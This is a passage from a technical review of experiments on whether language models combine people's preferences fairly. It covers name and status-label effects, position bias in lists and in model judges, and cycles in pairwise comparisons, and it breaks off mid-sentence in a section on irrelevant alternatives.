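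When names were visible, Claude's groups rarely matched the human choice but elected much better leaders. Qian and colleagues describe this as masking human bias, whereas Gemini and GPT mirrored it. When aliases replaced the names, Claude's share of male leaders rose 16 points, from 57% to 73% (95% confidence interval for the increase about 2 to 29 points), so hiding names does not guarantee less bias. Qian and colleagues suggest that visible names may have prompted Claude to correct for bias, and that it stopped doing so when the names were hidden.

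The candidate stage may also explain much of the rise. Groups in which every candidate was a man increased from 11 of 88 to 25 of 99, which accounts for about four fifths of the rise. In groups where only some candidates were men, Claude elected a man 54% of the time with visible names and 65% with aliases, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When Claude played men in the alias condition, it rated its willingness to lead at 5.95 on average, compared with 4.62 when it played everyone else. Without profiles, the two averages were almost the same, and the share of male leaders fell to 52%. Much of the imbalance therefore came from how Claude played men and women, before it compared any candidates.

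These elections provide little evidence about anonymity as a voting axiom, because a fixed rule counted the ballots and gave each voter the same weight. The members were themselves the candidates, so favouring male candidates is closer to a violation of neutrality. All four models are also small and more than a year old. The experiment does show that removing names from a prompt may leave other signs of identity, such as a person's writing style in the discussion.

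### Other people's answers with labels attached

Several experiments give a model someone else's answer and vary only the description of the source. These come closer to testing how much weight a model gives to a person's status, although most use questions with a correct answer.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections, on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. In the prompt, they told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, human experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for each group. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when told that nine others had given it.

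| Questions | Human experts | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. The percentages include mistakes the models would have made anyway, especially on the moral questions, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone.

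In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The models seldom changed their original answer. When they did, they moved towards a human expert's answer 81–95% of the time, but towards a friend's only 28–40% of the time.

A label can affect a model even if the label is unrelated to competence. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks, including line judgments, science questions and logic puzzles. Seven other participants gave the same wrong answer. In one version, the researchers assigned the model to Group Blue and the others to Group Blue or Group Green, without explaining the groups. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer.

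| Participants who gave the wrong answer | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

Swapping the colours barely changed the results, so the models were responding to group membership, not to a preference for blue. Without reasoning, sharing a meaningless group label made the models about 12 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer than being in the other group did. Reasoning reduced this difference to about 3 points.

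More realistic groups had different effects. Models followed other AI systems more often (17.4%) than unlabelled participants, and models from another family less often (6.9%). Their rate for humans (11.8%) was not clearly different from their rate for unlabelled participants. When models reasoned, membership no longer had a statistically clear effect, averaged over all three kinds of group.

Models followed their own group's wrong answer 16.7% of the time when nobody dissented, but 21.4% of the time when one participant from the other group gave the correct answer. If something similar happens with preferences, one outsider's objection could strengthen the majority's influence on the model, though Soffer and colleagues did not test that.

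Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, separated the effect of disagreement from that of prestige. Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence. Another assistant then disagreed without giving a reason. The prompt described it either as just another assistant or as a specialist in the subject. The table shows the effect of adding the specialist label, in percentage points.

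| Model | Answers reversed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

The accuracy changes for Mistral and Claude are compatible with no effect. Disagreement from a specialist still left all five models less accurate than their first answers, by 1.9 to 16.1 points, because they abandoned too many correct answers. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and then reverses 10% of its correct answers. It loses nine correct answers, so it must reverse nine of its ten wrong answers, or 90%, to break even. In general, if a model's first answers have accuracy a, revising helps only when its reversal rate for wrong answers, divided by its reversal rate for correct answers, exceeds a/(1 − a), which is 9 in this example.

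In their cleanest comparison, Tang and Lin gave both sources the same two-sentence argument. The specialist label raised reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). The effect seems smaller in newer models but has not disappeared.

### Why trust in experts is different from favouritism

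Giving an expert more weight on a question of fact can be correct. Suppose a model assigns an 80% chance to yes, which is odds of 4 to 1. A source that is right 90% of the time, and errs independently of the model, says no. The odds become 4 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.44, so the chance of yes falls to 31% and the model should change its answer. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the chance of yes is still 73% and the model should keep its answer. Bajaj and Tiganj's experts were right only half the time, but the models had no access to that information.

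This reasoning does not apply to preferences. A restaurant critic may know that a kitchen has declined, but the critic's preference for sushi should count as one vote unless the group has agreed otherwise.

The moral questions in Bajaj and Tiganj's study are the closest to questions of values, and the expert label had a slightly larger effect on them than on the other questions. But the models were judging whether an act was acceptable, and were scored against an answer key, rather than trying to satisfy several people who wanted different things.

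In the label experiments, the model can also form its own answer and then decide whether to change it, whereas a model that combines preferences should have no restaurant preference of its own. Soffer and colleagues also made the model a member of one of the groups, but an assistant is usually not a member of the group it serves. The percentages from these experiments therefore do not estimate how often a model would violate anonymity. The experiments do show that labels can change the influence of otherwise identical content, which is enough reason to test for the same effect on preferences.

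A direct test could have five people rate the same restaurants, tell the model that everyone's ratings count equally, and move the title "restaurant critic" from one person to another. The recommendation should change no more often than it does when the same prompt is repeated. In a separate version, the critic also reports that one kitchen has closed. The model should then drop that restaurant, whoever has the title. Comparing the two versions would show whether a model can use an expert's facts without giving extra weight to the expert's tastes.

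## Testing whether the order of people and options changes the result

A prompt has to list a group's members and their options in some order, even when the members are equals. If either order affects a model's recommendation, the model can violate a voting axiom. A model that always recommends what the first person listed wants violates anonymity, because its recommendation changes when that person swaps preferences with someone who wants something else. A model that always recommends the first option listed violates neutrality.

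### Changing one order at a time

Options often have letters as well as positions, and a model may favour the letter A wherever that option appears in the list. Tests should therefore vary the order of people, the order of options and the letters separately.

| What the test concerns | Change | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Position of people | Move each person's name and ballot together | Order and letters of the options |
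| Position of options | Move each option together with its letter | Order of the people, letters of the options |
| Letters of options | Exchange the letters throughout the prompt | Order of the people and the options |

In the test of people's positions, everyone keeps their own preferences, so the profile stays the same. Testers need this test as well as the name-swap test, because the effects of name and position can cancel out when people exchange preferences. Suppose one ballot favours x, the other favours y, and the model chooses x with these probabilities:

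| Who favours x | That ballot comes first | That ballot comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 30% |
| Ben | 70% | 50% |

Exchanging two people's preferences can fail to reveal that a model violates anonymity, because the effects of names and list order can cancel out. For example, a model might add 20 percentage points to the probability of an option if the person who favours it is listed first, and the same amount if that person is named Ben. If Ana is listed first and favours x, and she exchanges preferences with Ben, who is listed second, x loses the 20 points for being first but gains 20 for Ben's name, so its probability stays at 50%.

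When ballots are rankings, the order within each ballot expresses the preference, so the test should reorder only the separate list of options. If options keep their letters when they move, the list may start with B, which looks odd and might affect the answer. Labeling the options with arbitrary codes such as K, R and W avoids this.

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) tested the effects of option symbols and option order in multiple-choice questions, both separately and together. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option. For time horizons of one to five years, several model families usually changed their answer when the two options switched places. Changing the labels from a and b to x and y, with the order fixed, affected most models much less, although several were also less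 stable under this change at those horizons.

With more than two options, a tester can rotate the list so that every option appears once in every position. If order has no effect, each of the m positions should then hold the winner in 1/m of the runs, whatever the group prefers. This is because option x wins with the same probability pₓ in every rotation, and each position holds every option once, so a position's average chance of holding the winner is (Σₓ pₓ)/m = 1/m. The tester can also rotate the people. If their order has no effect, the person listed first should get their favourite as often, on average, as the person listed last.

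Effects that go in opposite directions in different profiles can cancel out in these averages, so the tester should also report how often the answer changes, compared with the repeat baseline.

If a model can declare a tie, running it twice with the options in opposite orders has four possible outcomes: the same option wins twice, both runs are ties, only one is a tie, or the same position wins twice. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts these outcomes separately. When four models had to pick the better of two summaries and could not declare a tie, the share of pairs in which the same position won twice ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

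If a model judged each pair in both orders and chose at random, it would pick the same position twice in half of all pairs, so that rate alone doesn't prove a position bias. But random choices would favour the first and second positions equally often, and some models favour one much more than the other. In a comparison of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second in both orders 68 times and the first in both orders 38 times.

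### Why position can matter

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens. In most chat models attention is causal, meaning that information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model can therefore use the first ballot when processing the second, but not the reverse. Early tokens can also affect the answer through more routes, because every later token can pass on their information.

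Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe how information moves through layer t with the matrix

Rₜ = (1 − λₜ)I + λₜAₜ.

Row i of Aₜ shows how much information token i takes from itself and each earlier token. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries a token's information forward unchanged, and λₜ is the weight on attention. Multiplying the matrices for all layers gives an estimate of each token's influence on the final position, where the model predicts the next token.

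A prompt of three tokens shows how this works. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can use.

| Influence on the final position | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual | 32% | 24% | 44% |

With attention alone, the first token's share of influence grows with each layer. The residual connection favours the most recent token, and the two together leave the middle token with the least influence. Position encoding, which gives the model information about where tokens are, can strengthen the bias towards later tokens if it gives nearby tokens more weight.

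*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) had already shown that causal attention favours early tokens and that some position encodings partly offset this. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, however, its attention-only theory predicts that all influence ends up on the first token as layers are added, which does not happen in real models. Including the residual connection reduced the average distance between predicted and measured influence from 0.62 to 0.09 across 30 combinations of models and datasets.

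This theory explains which parts of a prompt have the most influence, but not which restaurant a model will choose. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) distinguishes this kind of influence from a preference for options in certain places on a list. The study tested three small, older models on pairs and triples of résumés, and of paint colours for a child's room, in every order. The models tended to favour the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor. In one set of three colours, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one at its least random setting, although the theory usually predicts that the middle has the least influence.

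The architecture was the same in all these cases, so it can hardly explain the change of direction by itself. Models probably also learn from their training data where good answers tend to appear. The form of the question also affects the direction. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely, but towards the last by 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions and 12.9 points in forced choices.

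### How strong the effect is in recent models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have reordered the people or the options in a complete preference profile and compared the changes in a model's group choice with those that occur when the same prompt is repeated. Du measured how much group recommendations change on repetition but reports no such reordering. TradeoffBench comes close to such a test for options, and many of its models' choices followed the displayed position, but its "voters" were criteria rather than people. The other evidence on option order comes from factual questions, judgments of quality and models' own preferences.

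*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It tested eight models, which range from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters where the size is public. The researchers ran about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, four times each, once with the correct answer in each position (A, B, C and D). In another task, they gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and put that document in five different places.

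The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points, for tests in English. The models did not use their extended reasoning modes.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
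| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Position bias fell only unevenly with model size, although Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less of it. The smallest model had the largest gaps, but with direct answers, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight models and left none with a gap much above 5 points. The other two already had small gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4 points, and GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. The solved examples made the gap much wider for three models, which shows that a prompt can create position bias as well as reveal it.

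Some models with small gaps in English had much larger ones in other languages. With step-by-step answers, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages tested.

The pattern also depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer came first. With 20 documents, most models did better when the relevant one was near the beginning or end than in the middle. But each position had only 500 questions per language, so chance could explain gaps of two or three points.

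Li and colleagues describe models with extended reasoning as nearly immune to position bias. They base this on two DeepSeek models, one of which already had little bias when it answered step by step. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 models that judged pairs of answers, supports a more cautious conclusion. A model with no position bias would choose each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while Qwen3-8B was 19.2 points from it. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would all be within 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

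These studies also use measures that can miss individual changes. If moving the correct answer from A to B makes a model get 100 questions wrong that it previously got right, and 100 right that it previously got wrong, its accuracy stays the same even though 200 results have changed. Similarly, reordering a list of restaurants could have an average effect of zero even if it changes which restaurant some groups get.

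### Close choices

Position matters most when the options are about equally attractive to the model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested seven open-weight models on pairs of investments, with each pair shown in both orders. When one investment had a higher return and a lower risk, none of the 1,260 choices depended on position. When a higher return came with a higher risk, the models chose the same position in both orders 14% of the time. This rose to 42% when the two investments were about equally attractive to the model.

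One explanation is that models use position to break ties. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models forced to choose have learned to express indifference by always picking the option in the same position. Its evidence is that averaging the answers from both orders, which treats such cases as ties, predicted the models' other choices better.

Yin and colleagues show that some of these apparent ties hide a real preference. Suppose a model scores a at 5 and b at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness, it always chooses the first option, so it looks indifferent. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction affects the comparison, b wins 62.5% of runs across the two orders, which reveals the preference. In their colour tests, all three models chose the same position at least 98% of the time at the least random setting, at all four levels of quality. With more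 randomness, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level showed a significant preference between the colours.

Breaking an exact tie by position is fairly harmless, since a model that must name one winner has to break the tie somehow. But position can also make an option lose when the group slightly prefers it. Testers should therefore record how far the best option leads under the rule they care about, and report the effect of order separately for close and clear cases. They should look especially closely at profiles where the additive and least-misery rules pick different winners, because a model that isn't told which rule to use may rate the two winners about equally, and position may then decide between them.

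Step-by-step reasoning may not reduce position bias in such choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, it increased the bias in all four small models tested and reversed its direction in one, Qwen3-8B. For two equally attractive investments, the estimates imply that Llama 3.1 8B's chance of choosing the first rose from 54% to 93%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 58% to 24%.

This differs from what Li and colleagues found, probably because their questions had correct answers that reasoning could help find. When no answer is correct, reasoning can lead a model to either option. If this explanation is right, reasoning should reduce position effects when the group has named a voting rule, but may have little effect when it hasn't.

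A model that answers correctly and gives a good reason may still be affected by the order of the options. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models compare a sound research design with a version containing a planted flaw. The models often chose the sound design in one order but not the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it could find the flaw, but not reliably in both orders.

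### Summaries of articles and public comments

There is less evidence on whether the order of people changes the result. The closest studies examine summaries of what several people wrote, and their results appear to conflict.

For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders, which gave 240 summaries.

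Ma then compared each summary with its source articles in three ways. On BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, summaries were 0.02 to 0.04 points closer to whichever article came first. Scores for the second and third positions did not differ significantly. Position explained about 7% of the variation in scores for the supportive and neutral articles and 4% for the opposing ones. It had no significant effect on the other two measures, shared wording and factual support.

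*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closer to combining a group's preferences. It introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and 4,500 human judgments of model-written summaries. The researchers used the judgments to train a smaller model to score how well a summary represents a given opinion, then compared 18 models' summaries.

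To analyse the effect of order, the researchers collected 1,000 comments on each of two topics, tariffs and the effects of AI on people's lives. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised the first 500 comments and then all 1,000. The researchers averaged the scores over groups of 20 neighbouring positions in the list. The averages rose and fell without a steady trend, and the researchers concluded that position was not a major source of bias.

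| | Ma | *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in each prompt | 3 articles of 300–1,600 words | 500 or 1,000 comments |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-30B |
| Order | All six orders of each set | No reordering described |
| Measure | Similarity between summary and article | Trained model's score for how well the summary represents a comment |
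| Result | First article favoured on one of three measures | No steady trend along the list |

The length of the list could explain much of the difference. When there are only three articles, each stance appears once, so a model that neglects an article also neglects its stance. But many people make much the same point in a list of 1,000 comments, and if 200 of them write that tariffs raise prices, the summary will probably represent all 200, wherever their comments are in the list.

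The result also depends on the measure. Ma's three measures gave different results for the same summaries, and a score for how well a summary represents an opinion may miss subtle changes in framing. The trained model's scores are also imprecise. Across individual summaries, their correlation with human judgments was about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the next-best model.

Averaging over 20 positions could hide an advantage for the first comment. If that comment alone scored 0.04 higher, its group's average would rise by only 0.002. The analysis also didn't reorder the comments, so it can't separate the effect of a position from the effect of the comment in it. The result is reasonable evidence against a large, gradual bias along a long list, but weak evidence that order has no effect. It also doesn't show that GPT-5-mini is generally free of position bias, because the same model strongly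 favoured early or late options in other tasks.

Order would matter most for rare opinions, because nobody else in the list repeats them. Across DeliberationBank's ten topics, opinions that an automatic method classed as unusual already scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while opinions chosen at random differed from the rest by about 0.001. A better test would place one unusual comment at the beginning, middle and end of the list in turn, keep the others in the same order, and repeat this with many different comments. For a group choice, the tester could do the same with the only ballot that gives a strong reason against the majority's favourite, and count how often the recommendation changes.

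## Testing whether pairwise judgments form cycles

Asking a model to compare options two at a time, showing each pair in both orders, avoids long lists and cancels out much of the position bias. But someone then has to combine the answers, which may form a cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

### Cycles in the group and cycles in the judge

Suppose five people rank three options.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
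|---|---|
| 2 | a over b over c |
| 2 | b over c over a |
| 1 | c over a over b |

Option a beats b by 3 votes to 2, b beats c by 4 to 1, and c beats a by 3 to 2. Each person's ranking is coherent, but the majorities form a cycle because a different group of people makes up each majority. A model that counted every vote correctly would report the same cycle.

When a single judge compares options by its own standard, such as which of two essays is better, a cycle instead means that the judge either applied different standards to different pairs or chose partly at random, because no ranking puts a above b, b above c and c above a.

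When a model compares pairs of options for a group, a tester can trace a cycle in its answers to its source by working out the majority preference for every pair. The cycle comes from the model if the majority preferences have no cycle, and from the group if they do and the model's answers match them on every pair. With five voters, three options and every ranking equally likely, only about 7% of profiles have a majority cycle, so the tester should include some profiles built to have one.

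Whether pairwise judgments can form a cycle also depends on the rule the model applies. The additive and least-misery rules give each option a score that does not depend on the other options. Comparing these scores cannot create a cycle, so a model that applies either rule correctly to people's ratings will never produce one, except among tied options.

### Telling noise from incoherence

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a single cycle is weak evidence that its preferences are cyclic. Suppose a model prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, each with 90% probability. If the tester asks about each pair once, the answers form a cycle 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The tester therefore has to repeat each comparison and estimate p(ab), the probability that the model chooses a over b.

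Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, apply two conditions to such probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if p(ab) ≥ ½ and p(bc) ≥ ½, then p(ac) ≥ ½. In other words, the model's usual choices have to fit one ranking. The mixture condition allows the model to have several coherent rankings and pick one at random for each answer. With up to five options, some mixture of rankings can explain the probabilities exactly when every three options satisfy

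p(ab) + p(bc) − p(ac) ≤ 1.

Since p(ac) = 1 − p(ca), this is the same as p(ab) + p(bc) + p(ca) ≤ 2. The limit is 2 because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle.

| Behaviour | p(ab) | p(bc) | p(ca) | Sum | Do the usual choices cycle? | Can a mixture explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking with some noise | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | No | Yes |
| Shares of the five voters | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.00 | Yes | Yes |
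| Two clear choices, one close | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.35 | No | No |
| The same cycle every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | Yes | No |

The five voters reach exactly 2 because each of their rankings agrees with two steps of the cycle.

Song and colleagues asked ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to choose between pairs of gambles. They used five sets of gambles, wrote the amounts and probabilities in six ways, and collected 20 answers for each pair. Of 600 tests, only 11 gave substantial evidence against a condition, and ten of those were against the mixture condition. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

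These models are old, and a model can easily pass the tests without having consistent preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders of each pair, so a model that always chose the first gamble would appear to choose each gamble half the time and would satisfy both conditions. Testers should therefore also report how often a model's choice changes when the order is reversed.

### How often model judges cycle

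Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two answers was better, using 20 models' answers to a varied set of instructions. They presented each pair twice in each order and averaged the judge's probabilities. They then took three models at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences violated transitivity.

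| The three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly better, two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, one clearly worse | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed cycles most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles was high throughout, not far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

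Position bias explains many of the cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions when the answers switched places. Both judges produced cycles much more often on instructions where this happened. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles on instructions where none of its preferences depended on the order, so position bias was not the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may use different criteria for different pairs when the answers are about equally good.

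Averaging judgments over both orders of presenting the options reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17–44% compared with choosing an order at random, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Giving the judge a checklist of criteria helped a little. Step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and letting the judge declare ties increased both.

Newer judges still produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

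#### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Many leaderboards save effort by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20, and on average two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models.

This happened even though GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, averaged over all the instructions, contained no cycle. Inconsistencies in the strength of those preferences were enough to cause it. For example, one model tied with a second, which won 68% of its comparisons with a third. The first should then also have won about 68% against the third, but it won 72%.

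Xu and colleagues' remedy was to compare every model with every other in a round-robin tournament, then rank the models by their scores from a Bradley–Terry fit. Bradley–Terry gives each model i a score βᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)). The fit finds the scores that make the observed results most likely.

After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, the new ranking had a Kendall correlation of 86.3% with a ranking based on people's votes, compared with 82.1% for the fixed baseline. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the new ranking puts four more pairs in the same order as the human ranking does. A full tournament requires many comparisons, but Xu and colleagues got nearly the same results with fewer by matching each new model mainly against others of similar strength.

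A Bradley–Terry fit gives every option a score even when the judge's answers contain many cycles. The final ranking doesn't show these cycles, so testers should report them separately.

#### Why published rates differ so much

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, compared with 4–8% for GPT-4-Turbo, but it uses a different measure, the share of answers that belong to a cycle of any length. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the worst to the best. All seven answers then belong to a cycle, a rate of 100%, but only 5 of the 35 possible sets of three (14%) form a cycle.

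Yu and colleagues also treated a pair as a tie if the judge's choice changed when the two options switched order. If a ties with b, b ties with c, and a beats c, their measure counts all three as part of a cycle. That pattern may only mean that a is slightly better than b, and b slightly better than c, with each difference too small for the judge to notice.

Averages can also hide how many cases contain a cycle. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the models judged how coherent the summaries were, only 0.8–4.1% of sets of three formed a cycle, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one. Much of this difference is expected, because eight summaries make 56 sets of three, and if each had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, 43% of documents would have at least one. But the cycles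 also clustered, and on one document 30% of Mistral Small's sets of three formed a cycle. For group choices, the share of groups with a cycle is more useful than the share of sets of three, because each group cares only about its own decision.

Testers do not have to check every set of three. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula for the number of cyclic sets among n options when option i wins sᵢ of its comparisons:

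n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all sets of three options. The second term counts the sets without a cycle, since exactly one option in each of them beats the other two.

#### Fewer cycles and better judgments

A judge can be unreliable even if its judgments never form a cycle. For example, it could follow a new, unrelated ranking in each run. Another judge could produce the same cycles in every run and so always reach the same final ranking.

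Pokharel and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast when three small models ranked people for housing support and emergency care. Llama 3 8B produced the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B produced the most on three of them, yet its final rankings varied least between runs on all four. A tester should therefore measure both cycles and variation between runs.

Removing cycles does not necessarily make judgments more accurate. Yu and colleagues trained a small model on Qwen2.5-Max's judgments, once on all of them and once after filtering out roughly 20% to break up the cycles. Filtering reduced the share of answers in cycles from 64.3% to 50.5%, but agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Gupta and Kumar found that removing cycles by reversing as few judgments as possible did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones.

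*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The comparisons behind most of these problems often matter least for recovering the overall ranking, since swapping two similar options barely changes a long ranking. In a group choice, however, the two closest options may be the top two, and their order decides which one wins.

### Several orderings inside one model

Most methods for ranking options from a model's comparisons assume that the model has one underlying ordering plus random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this assumption. If noise affects each option's score independently and in the same way, the probabilities must satisfy a stricter condition than those above. Whenever p(ab) and p(bc) are both at least ½, p(ac) must be at least the larger of the two.

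Seven open-weight models compared every pair from a set of 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. The researchers varied the wording, presented each pair in both orders, and gave the items random labels. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations of transitivity were larger than a single ordering with random noise would produce, and significant violations remained when the wording and order were fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

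The researchers then tested a mixture model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Each ordering has its own Bradley–Terry scores and its own chance of answering at random. They fitted the mixture to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most combinations of language model and task, it predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

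The number of orderings needed varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost all five. Some of the orderings reflect confusion more than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering of cities by population put Denver 41st out of 50, but two others put it third. The researchers acknowledge that noise affecting several items at once could look like several orderings. They have not confirmed the orderings by other means, such as examining the models' reasoning.

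A model can have a single coherent ordering and still represent a group poorly, because it may take one side of a disagreement within the group. Gemma 4 31B's moral ordering, which protects children and pregnant women, resembles the one behind 59% of human answers in the same analysis. Another 26% of human answers came from an ordering that instead protects doctors, executives and other high-status people.

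Asking the questions both separately and together can help reveal a mixture. If a model held the five voters' rankings in the same proportions and picked one at random for each answer, its answers to three separate questions would form a cycle 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 32% of the time. If it made all three comparisons in one response and used the same ranking throughout, it would never produce a cycle. A large drop in cycles when the questions are asked together would fit the mixture explanation but would not prove it, because a model that sees its earlier answers may make the later ones consistent with them.

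### Adding an option

Even if a model's pairwise judgments never cycle, they may not predict how it chooses from a longer list. For a chooser that answers with probabilities, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) defines independence of irrelevant alternatives as the condition that the ratio p(a)/p(b) stays the same whichever other options are on the list.

People violate this axiom too, sometimes for good reason. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. If an identical blue bus starts running, the commuter will probably split the bus trips between the two. The odds of driving rather than taking the red bus then rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The commuter has done nothing irrational, so near-duplicate options make a poor test of the axiom.

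*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* avoids the problem by adding an option that nobody should want. Twelve models chose between two investments, then chose again after the researchers added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than both. If the odds between the original two change by a factor of R (with R ≥ 1), the score is

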